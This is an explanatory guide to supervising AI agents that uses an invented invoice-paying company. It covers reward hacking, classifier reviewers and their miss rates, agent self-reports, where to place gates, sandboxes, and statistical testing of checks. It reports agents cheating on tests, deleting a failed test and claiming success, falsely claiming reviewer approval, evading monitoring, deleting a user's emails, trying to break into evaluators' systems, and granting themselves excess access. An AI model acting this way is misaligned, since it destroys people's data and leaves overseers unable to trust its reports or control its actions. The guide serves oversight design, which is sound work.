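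Agents may also cheat to pass an automated check instead of doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

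The company should therefore hide some of its tests from the agent and make sure that the agent can't edit any of them. If several agents share a record of past work, the company should also remove any cheats that the checks caught, because other agents could learn from them.

### Separate AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can handle cases that no fixed rule covers. At five cents per review, checking every payment the original invoice agent makes would cost $2.25 an hour, compared with $37.50 for the manager.

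Anthropic describes one such reviewer, a two-stage classifier. The agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without review. For other actions, a fast first stage flags anything suspicious, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. The second stage reduces false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but lets more dangerous actions through.

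The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. Removing tool results keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file. When both were put back, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of real dangerous actions.

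That test consisted of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advised against using the classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

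Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety. Apollo attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate across all of Apollo's examples fell from 12% to 7%. It also fell on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Blocking dangerous actions is easier than judging whether ordinary work is correct. The classifier doesn't examine code that the agent writes inside the project, and a payment to the wrong supplier looks like any other payment. OpenAI uses an AI reviewer to check whether code is correct. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the reviewer was checking every proposed change to the company's internal code. The reviewer did considerably better when it had access to the whole codebase,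 not just the changed lines.

More than 80% of developers' reactions to the AI reviewer's comments were positive. This doesn't measure the reviewer's catch rate, because developers could react only to the comments it made. The comments were also hard to judge. Several times, Trębacz thought a comment on her own code was wrong and realised only after an hour's work that it was right. She also saw developers starting to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe, which can lead them to catch fewer problems themselves.

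### Shared blind spots

OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer were parts of the same model. Trębacz warned that the writer might therefore produce code that gets past the reviewer by default. Anthropic's classifier, which checks Claude models, is also a Claude model.

Two copies of a model can share a mistaken belief, such as how a tax rule applies to freight charges. The agent misapplies the rule, and the reviewer makes the same mistake and approves the work. The errors that remain in finished work are also the ones the agent is worst at noticing. Suppose the invoice agent makes 100 errors and fixes 90 of them. A reviewer with the same abilities and information might be able to recognise only the same 90. It could catch 90 of 100 randomly planted errors, but none of the ten left in the agent's work. Real reviewers won't match the agent this closely, but the company should still test a reviewer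 on errors its agent has actually made.

Blind spots can also come from shared information. If a fraudster sends a convincing invoice with a new bank account number, two models from different developers may both accept it. A simple program that compares the number with one the company confirmed by telephone would catch the fraud. Narrow instructions can cause a reviewer to miss problems too. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that leave out safety hazards when given a narrow task, although they would otherwise report them. A reviewer told only to compare totals may not mention that the supplier's address has changed.

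A fresh copy of the same model can still be a useful reviewer if it hasn't seen the agent's reasoning. In Anthropic's replay of the Mythos 5 incident, fresh copies recognised most of the evidence that the model had explained away during the run. A model from a different developer may share fewer of the agent's beliefs, and giving the reviewer other documents, such as contracts, makes it less dependent on the information the agent had.

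To see how much a second checker adds, the company can give both checkers the same work and fill in a table like the one for Anthropic's experiment. The important number is how many of the first checker's misses the second one finds. Checking more often won't catch errors that both checkers always miss.

### The agent's own report

An agent can't report an error it hasn't noticed, and agents don't reliably report what they should have noticed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, but the agents' write-ups overstated their results. A manager who read only the write-ups would have thought the project had gone better than it did.

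Agents also fail to report breaking rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which models had to find a hidden code by hacking, within set limits. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert, so AISI didn't have to depend on the model to report it.

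How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

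These rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also come from Gray Swan's scenarios, not from paying invoices. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

How useful a clean report is, meaning an agent's statement that it didn't cheat, depends on how often the model cheats. Suppose an agent admits half of its cheating when asked and never confesses to something it didn't do. For a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs, a clean report lowers the chance that it cheated to 0.4%, which adds little because the chance was already low. For one that cheats in 62.8% of runs, the chance is still 46% after a clean report, which is far too high to rely on the report alone.

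An agent's report of a problem is much more useful than its report that all went well. If the invoice agent reports that it couldn't match an invoice or wasn't sure about a supplier, a person should look into it. The company can use such reports to add checks, but not to remove any.

### Which checker for which error

| Type of error | Main checker | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment or wrong total | Automated test on every payment | Manager reads a sample |
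| Payment to a fraudster's account | Automated test against confirmed bank details | Person telephones the supplier about any change |
| Destructive or unauthorised command | Separate AI reviewer, before the command runs | Expert, for high-stakes systems |
| Wrong matching rule | AI reviewer that compares payments with contracts | Manager works out some payments herself |
| Defect in code that passes its tests | AI reviewer with access to the whole codebase | Skilled programmer with enough time |
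| Poor judgment, such as believing a supplier's excuse | Person who decides before seeing the agent's answer | AI reviewer from a different developer |
| Cheating on tests | Tests that the agent can't see or edit | AI reviewer that reads the log of actions |
| Unfinished or uncertain work | Agent's own report | Automated count of unprocessed invoices |

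## Decide which actions must wait for a check

How much harm a check prevents depends on when it happens and who does it. Even a checker that catches every error can't bring back a payment that went to the wrong account an hour ago. The invented company can check its invoice agent when the agent proposes a plan, before a particular action, at set times during the night, when the agent asks for help, or when it has finished.

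| Place for the check | What it can still prevent | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | All harm from a misunderstood task, but no slips in carrying it out | One wait before work starts |
| Gate before an action | Harm from that action, even if it is irreversible | Seconds per action for a program, hours if the person is asleep |
| Scheduled check during the run | Further harm from errors the agent has already made | None if the agent keeps working meanwhile |
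| Stop that the agent requests | Harm from problems the agent has noticed | Until somebody answers |
| Review at the end | Harm that begins only when somebody uses the result | The result waits for the review |

Suppose the agent intends to accept any invoice within 10% of the purchase order. If it puts this rule in its plan, the manager can remove it before it costs anything. If she finds the rule in a check after four hours, it has cost $1,600, and if she finds it at the end of the night, it has cost $3,200. But approving the plan doesn't help if the agent adopts the rule later, at two in the morning.

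A review at the end works best for work that has no effect until somebody uses it, such as a report or a change to a program. The reviewer also needs something to check against. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI products tell users to double-check results but give them almost no way to do it. A manager checking payments would need to see each one beside the invoice, the order and the confirmed bank details.

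Checks that need a person's approval interrupt long runs the most. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions now that a classifier, instead of the user, approves its commands. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning. If it had needed a person's approval at 10:15 p.m., it would probably have done nothing more until morning.

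The company can avoid most of this delay by moving the irreversible action to the end. The agent prepares payments all night but sends none, and the bank receives the batch after the morning check. Until then, any error in the batch can still be undone. Suppliers get their money a few hours later, which rarely matters if the company pays before the due date.

### When a gate is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the gate's catch rate and k the cost of checking one action. A gate is worth using when

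p × L × d > k

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account (p = 0.001) and each mistake loses $20,000. The expected loss is $20 per payment, or $7,200 a night. The manager's review takes six minutes and costs $5. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

| Gate | Catch rate | Saving per payment | Cost per payment |
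|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 89% | $17.80 | $0.05 |
| Tired person | 13.6% | $2.72 | $5.00 |

The automated gate is worth having, but the tired person's review costs more than it saves. A $5 review is worth the money only if it catches at least a quarter of the wrong payments. A one-minute review costs 83 cents, so if there were no other gate, it would pay for itself even if it caught only 13.6% of them.

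The cost k should include false alarms. If the automated gate blocks 0.4% of correct payments and each takes $10 of somebody's time to sort out, this adds four cents per payment. The total is then nine cents, and the gate breaks even if it catches about one in 220 wrong payments. A gate that recognises 89% of dangerous commands may recognise far fewer wrong bank accounts, so the $17.80 figure is uncertain, but the gate is still worth having because it needs to catch so few wrong payments to break even.

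A second gate is worthwhile only if it costs less than the losses it prevents from errors that the first gate misses. With the automated gate in place, the expected loss is $2.20 per payment, so a $5 review of every payment can't be worthwhile even if it catches every error. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. At that rate, adding a person would save 11 cents per payment, less than the cost of a one-minute review.

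Manager review is worth its cost for payments that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 2% of payments go to new or changed bank accounts, and 4% of those are mistakes. The expected loss per payment to these accounts is $800, of which $88 remains after the automated gate. A $5 review that catches half of the remaining errors saves $44 on average. The manager can review all of these payments, about seven a night, for $36.

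For reversible actions, L should include only the harm that happens before a later check would find the error. If refiling an invoice takes $5 of a clerk's time, a gate on filing saves less than half a cent per invoice, so the company can leave misfiled invoices for the scheduled checks. As with the check interval, an average is the wrong guide when one loss could ruin the company or injure somebody. Actions that risk such a loss need a gate even when the estimated chance of an error is too small to justify one on average.

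### What Claude Code's records reveal about placement

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. These rates don't measure what share of mistakes users catch. Some of the rejected plans may have been sound, and if only 3% of the single actions were unwanted, rejecting 3% would be ideal. To compare how well users catch mistakes in plans and in single actions, researchers would have to plant known mistakes in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

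The 3% rejection rate also leaves out many actions that users have chosen not to be asked about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) gave an approval rate of about 93% in May, so the rejection rate seems to have fallen from about 7% to 3% by August. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have made fewer unwanted requests.

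Having the manager approve the agent's plan takes little work, and that is a stronger reason to do it than these percentages. She can read one plan before she goes home, and correcting it is easy because the agent hasn't done any work yet. She should ask for the plan to include anything that would affect many payments, such as the matching rules, the exceptions and the expected total.

The evidence on stops that agents request is similarly uncertain. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its stops increase faster with complexity than users' interruptions do. This suggests Claude can tell hard tasks from easy ones to some extent. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as its planning mode may affect the result.

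Complex tasks also give an agent more to ask about. If a complex task involves five times as many decisions as a simple one, an agent that asks twice as often is asking less per decision. It would be more useful to know what share of serious errors Claude asked about first, which a count of questions can't show.

Claude stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting in only 11% of cases. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35%, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to ask for missing access in 12%. During an unattended night, any of these stops could waste the remaining hours, so the invoice agent should set a doubtful invoice aside for the morning and continue with the next one.

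### Gates that the agent can't skip

An instruction to wait for approval doesn't guarantee a check if the agent can ignore it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email in February. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the agent condensed its working memory. The agent began deleting messages, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

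With read-only access to the mailbox, OpenClaw could have lost the instruction without deleting anything. Yue's experience is also a reason to test the stop button from wherever the person on call will be. Her case doesn't seem to be isolated, since SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents acting outside their authority in 19.2% of test runs.

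An agent may also bypass a required check if the check relies on the agent's own report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Around 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and around 2% contained severe misrepresentations of success. Some agents merged code into the main version without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

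The invented company should therefore keep the bank credentials in a separate program. The agent submits a payment, and the checker records its decision directly in that program. The program sends the money only if it finds an approval for that exact amount and account. If the agent later changes either one, it needs a new approval.

The checker also needs to know the circumstances, because the same action can be harmless in one case and harmful in another. Before the agent sends code to a repository, auto mode looks up whether the repository is public or private. Before the agent runs a command that would discard unsaved work, auto mode looks up whether the project contains any. For a payment, the checker needs the confirmed bank details and the list of invoices the company has already paid.

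Some actions should be blocked during a run, with no option to approve them. Auto mode's classifier is designed to always block sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. Engineers at Nuro have blocked recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything inside it.

Users also keep some decisions for themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Before auto mode existed, a Nuro engineer built a prototype that let a small model approve the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. These examples come from Vorwerck's interviews for customer stories on the developer's own website, so they are better evidence of what users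 worry about than of how well the checks work.

### Designs that limit how far an error can reach

Checks miss some errors, so the company also needs to limit the damage an error can do. In its May account of containment, Anthropic separates the chance of a failure from the "blast radius", the most damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the potential damage grows as agents gain more abilities and access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

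A *sandbox* is a closed environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The invoice agent could work on a copy of the accounts with no connection to the bank. In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Somebody also has to confirm that the sandbox is closed, as incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed.

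With a *staged release*, the agent's work takes effect a little at a time. The company might send ten payments, check them carefully and then send the rest. If a wrong rule affects 20% of payments, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will be affected. If it affects 2%, the chance is only 18%. A staged release will therefore usually catch common errors but miss rare ones.

Saved copies let the company undo changes to its own records. It could save the ledger before each batch of 100 invoices and, if something goes wrong, restore the last good copy and redo the work since then. Restoring a copy can't recall a payment or an email. The copies also have to be stored where the agent can't change or delete them. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database and its backups with a single command.

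A spending limit caps losses even if nobody notices an error. If the payment program allows no more than $20,000 a night in total to accounts the company hasn't paid before, misread account numbers can't cost more than that a night, however many there are. The limit should apply to the total because an agent could get around a limit on single payments by splitting a large one. Time limits work in a similar way. If the agent's access to the payment program expires after four hours and only a completed check renews it, payments stop when someone forgets the check.

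Auto mode also limits repeated attempts. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This helps because a blocked agent often tries another route. If each attempt at a harmful action independently has an 89% chance of being caught, an agent that makes three attempts has a 30% chance of getting at least one through, and one that can keep trying will eventually succeed. If nobody is awake to approve actions when the limit is reached, the agent should stop.

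A fixed limit on the number of blocks may not suit a long run. If all 4,800 steps in the invoice agent's night went through a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, there would be about 19 false alarms a night. The agent would reach the limit of 20 on almost half of all nights without doing anything wrong. If only the 360 payments went through the classifier, there would be one or two false alarms. For runs of different lengths, a limit on the rate of blocks makes more sense than a limit on the total.

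### Voting on every step

The most extreme option is to check every step before the next one starts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that does this. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could handle five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

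MAKER gives each move to a separate group of agents. Each agent receives only the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system accepts the first answer to lead every other by three votes, then passes the new position to the next group. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, completed the whole puzzle this way without an error.

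If each answer has a chance p of being right, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting. If an answer must lead by two votes to be accepted, the chance is 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. A lead of three takes about three times as many model calls as asking once.

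The calculation assumes that wrong answers are independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, a few steps were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

To reduce shared errors, MAKER discards any answer that is too long or badly formatted and requests a new one. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When the researchers repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps.

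Voting requires answers that a program can compare. Two agents that choose the same move give identical answers, but two good emails to a supplier will almost never match word for word. The same problem arises if each agent makes a long series of moves, because a vote counts only when the whole series matches. In the researchers' model, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps each agent takes. They suggest using another AI model to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing, but that model could make mistakes too.

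The puzzle was also favourable because the researchers supplied the strategy, which the agents only had to follow, and knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate before the full run. They acknowledge that open-ended steps, such as devising a strategy, are harder to handle, and that some tasks may not divide into small enough pieces. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle perfectly, but the researchers chose it to test reliability.

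Voting can lower accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If only 40% of its answers are right and the rest agree on the same mistake, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of three 23% of the time. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) therefore classes MAKER's votes as random repetition rather than a check on whether an answer is correct.

The invoice agent could use voting to read invoice numbers, totals and bank details, because those answers can be checked for an exact match. Voting would protect against occasional misreadings, but not against a forged invoice, which every agent would read correctly.

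### Checks before and after actions at Anthropic

Anthropic combines both kinds of check for agents that work on its own systems. Auto mode is the default for all its internal use of Claude Code, so a classifier examines risky actions before they happen. Anthropic gives three examples of actions it stopped:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
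- In a long session, Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- When an employee asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

A review the next morning could have corrected the access role, perhaps before anyone misused it, but it couldn't have made a published report secret again. One reason to check afterwards too is that we can't tell from three chosen successes how many actions the classifier missed. The search of old test records that uncovered the cybersecurity incidents was one such check, and it came months late. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* that Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes.

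In September, Anthropic began publishing a measure of its ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems. It said it would give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so they could verify its safety practices and monitor such figures. Any such figure has to separate the share of actions that monitors examine from the share of harmful ones they recognise. If monitors examine 90% of actions and recognise 80% of the harmful ones among them, 28% of harmful actions go undetected.

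The timing of an alert also matters. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring prevents harm by triggering automatic safeguards or a human review. If an alert about a midnight payment sits in a queue until morning, neither happens in time to stop the payment.

Catch rates can also fall as models change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If the catch rate of the company's automated gate fell from 89% to 60%, the gate would still save $12 per payment and be worth using. But the expected loss that gets past it would rise from $2.20 to $8 per payment, and the company wouldn't know unless it tested the gate again.

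## Test the checks and decide when a longer run is justified

When a check finds nothing, either the agent made no errors or the checker missed them. The invented company can't tell which from its ordinary records, because missed errors don't appear there. It has to test the checks by planting errors, reviewing some work twice or comparing two checkers. It needs the results before it lets the invoice agent run for longer, because the evidence for allowing a longer run is that checks on earlier runs found nothing wrong.

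### Planted errors

The company can test a checker by planting known mistakes in the work the checker receives and counting how many the checker finds. Suppose it adds 30 wrong payments to a month's batches and the finance manager finds 21. Her estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 83%. The payment program needs a list of the planted payments so that it never sends one.

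The planted errors must be hard enough to find that they show which checks work better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. The first set was too easy to show differences between the models, so Litvak made subtler errors, many of them by deleting a sentence instead of inserting a mistake. The best system, GPT-5.5, then found 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30.

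Together, all the systems found 93 errors. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. If all the errors had been equally hard to find and the 11 ranked systems had missed them independently, the chance of even one error getting past them all would have been less than 2%. Running the same model three times didn't uncover extra errors. The company should therefore plant omissions too, for example by removing a supplier's credit note from the agent's list of deductions.

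Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the others were correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of an AI checker for published AI research, measured both the catch rate and false alarms. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to estimate the catch rate, then judged whether 316 problems that the checker had reported in 60 published papers were real. The company could measure false alarms by having someone re-examine the payments that the manager rejects.

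A bigger problem is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak acknowledges this, and Anthropic warns that its classifier's 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks is not its miss rate in real use. The best errors to plant are ones the agent has made. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing companies' agents, turns failures in live use into permanent test cases. An agent passes a case only if it succeeds in every one of several replays, since a single success could be luck. A company can use these cases to test its agent and its checkers.

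### Second reviews of a random sample

Planting errors tests a check only on the kinds of errors somebody thought of. To find other kinds, a second reviewer can recheck a random sample of the work that passed the first check, ideally without seeing the first reviewer's notes.

When errors are rare, rechecking takes many hours for each error it finds. The agent gets about 0.24% of invoices wrong, and if the manager catches 70% of those errors, 0.07% of invoices still contain one. Rechecking 2,500 invoices would take about 42 hours and find, on average, no more than two errors. Two errors are too few to estimate a rate, although a single unfamiliar one could justify the time by revealing a gap in the checks.

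The result also depends on how strict the reviewer is. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes by AI scribes, products that listen to medical consultations and write them up. Changing only the review standard moved the share of notes with a reported problem from 28% to 97%. The company should write down what counts as an error before the review starts, or it can't compare one month's results with the next. AI models reviewed the notes in that study for about $530, less than a dollar a note, so a company can afford a large sample if it trusts an AI reviewer.

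### Estimating the misses from two checkers

Suppose the manager and an AI reviewer separately check the same payments. The manager finds 12 errors, the AI reviewer finds 15, and nine errors are on both lists. The AI reviewer found nine of the manager's 12, which suggests a catch rate of 75%. If its 15 errors are 75% of the total, there are 20 errors. The general formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each checker found and m is the number both found. Here the two lists contain 18 different errors, so about two remain. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals.

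The formula assumes that the second checker is no more likely to find an error the first checker found than one it missed. Anthropic's August experiment can be used to test this assumption because Anthropic knew how many commands were dangerous. Testers blocked 143 commands, the classifier blocked 937, and both blocked 137. The formula gives an estimate of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978, while the true number was 1,053.

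The estimated total is only 7% too low, but the company wants to know how many errors both checkers missed. The testers and the classifier caught 943 commands between them, so the formula implies that they missed 35, but they actually missed 110. The estimate is too low because the two checkers tended to catch the same commands. Nothing in the calculation reveals this, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the total, from 947 to 1,008, doesn't contain the true total of 1,053.

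Checkers with different specialities cause the opposite mistake. If a program catches duplicate payments and the manager catches bad judgments, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of errors.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used a version of this method to count actions missing from all of an agent's logs. In tests where logging software really lost records, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, excluding 23 other runs with integrity problems. This result depended on having a record of the system's final state as well as logs of the agent's activity. With the activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

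Theodoro also simulated losses that were a fifth more common for actions the final state couldn't show. The share of correct intervals fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. Theodoro therefore concludes that people have to judge the method's reliability from the design of the system, because the estimate doesn't show when it is unreliable.

For the invoice agent, a good pair of checkers would be a manager who reads invoices and a program that compares the accounts with suppliers' statements. If the same errors are easy for both to catch, the company should treat the estimate as a minimum.

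### How many clean runs are enough

If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance is less than 5% when p is above about 3/n, so after n clean runs, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

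A short record is weak evidence of reliability. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. (Their company makes software that controls what agents may do.) Each failure also raises the number of runs needed. The middle column of the table comes from *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify AI control systems, and the last column applies the same method to a stricter target.

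| Failures seen | Runs to show a rate under 5%, at 90% confidence | Runs to show a rate under 1%, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |

The company has to choose carefully whether to count nights or payments. The invoice agent finishes only 38% of nights without an error, so it will never run 300 nights in a row without one. It could make 3,000 correct payments in a row in about eight nights, which would show that fewer than 0.1% of payments are wrong. But at 360 payments a night, an error rate of 0.1% still means a wrong payment about every three nights. If the company tests by the night, it could count only serious failures, such as a loss of more than $5,000.

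A run counted as clean may also contain a failure that the check missed. If the check catches a fraction d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs becomes 3/(dn). At a 70% catch rate, 300 clean runs give a bound of 1.4%, and the company needs about 430 to get below 1%. If the check caught only 13.6% of failures, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment, the bound after 300 clean runs would be 7.4%.

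Repeating the same work adds less evidence than it seems to. An agent's results can vary between attempts, but some batches are harder than others, so repeated runs on the same batch aren't independent. Ten runs on each of 30 old batches therefore provide less evidence than 300 independent runs. If each batch gave the same result every time, they would provide only as much evidence as 30 runs, and the bound would be 10% instead of 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that a long record without failures may occur because the software has no faults or because the tests are so alike that they all give the same result. More tests of the same kind can't show which explanation is correct.

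Clean records are least useful for judging the risk of rare disasters. Kaur compares two possible rates of harm, 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean record of 520 trials is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it hardly helps her choose between them. For these failures, gates and limits on damage matter more than a longer test record. Tracking near misses can also help. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends it because near misses are usually much more common than accidents, so developers can learn from them sooner. The company's near misses are the wrong payments that its gate stops.

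### When short runs are evidence about long ones

If the hazard rate is constant, only the total number of hours matters. Three hundred eight-hour nights without a serious failure add up to 2,400 hours, so the hazard rate is below 3/2,400, or 0.00125 per hour. A 24-hour run would then have at most a 3% chance of a serious failure.

This calculation can be badly wrong if the hazard rate rises during a run. Suppose the agent never fails seriously in the first eight hours but has a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour after that. It would complete 300 eight-hour nights without a serious failure, yet have an 80% chance of one in a 24-hour run. More eight-hour nights would not reveal the problem. If the hazard rate falls during a run, pooling short runs is safe, because it overestimates the risk of a long one.

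The evidence is mixed on whether the hazard rate rises or falls during a run, but long runs create conditions that short ones never reach. For example, an agent may have to condense its working memory, as apparently happened before Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails. In Mittal's experiments, success fell faster as the number of steps grew when agents saw only a shortened history. If an agent condenses its memory after ten hours, a company can't learn how this affects the agent from eight-hour runs.

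Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar gap. Some evaluators divide a dangerous task into stages, start the agent from a prepared position at each stage and record whether it succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that repeated failure in these tests is evidence only about single attempts from prepared positions. In real use the agent could make many attempts, so its overall chance of success could be much higher. Likewise, an invoice agent that starts each night with a clean workspace provides little evidence about one that carries its notes and mistakes forward for a week.

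### What researchers have measured

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026) proposes 12 measures of an agent's reliability. They cover whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with reworded instructions and technical faults, whether its confidence matches its results, and how often and how badly it breaks rules.

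Average accuracy hides some of these differences. An agent that succeeds four times in five on every task scores 0.36 out of 1 for consistent outcomes. An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are 80% accurate, but the second is much easier to supervise because a company can learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one with 165 general assistant tasks and one with 26 airline customer service tasks. They ran each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Agents often failed to repeat a success. They usually coped with technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. In customer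 service, their most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for a company that pays invoices.

The overall improvement is small partly because of how the researchers built the score. Most models were already close to the maximum for coping with faults and changed data formats, so those parts of the score could hardly rise. The score also leaves out rule-breaking, which the researchers report separately. Rule-breaking fell markedly in the newest models.

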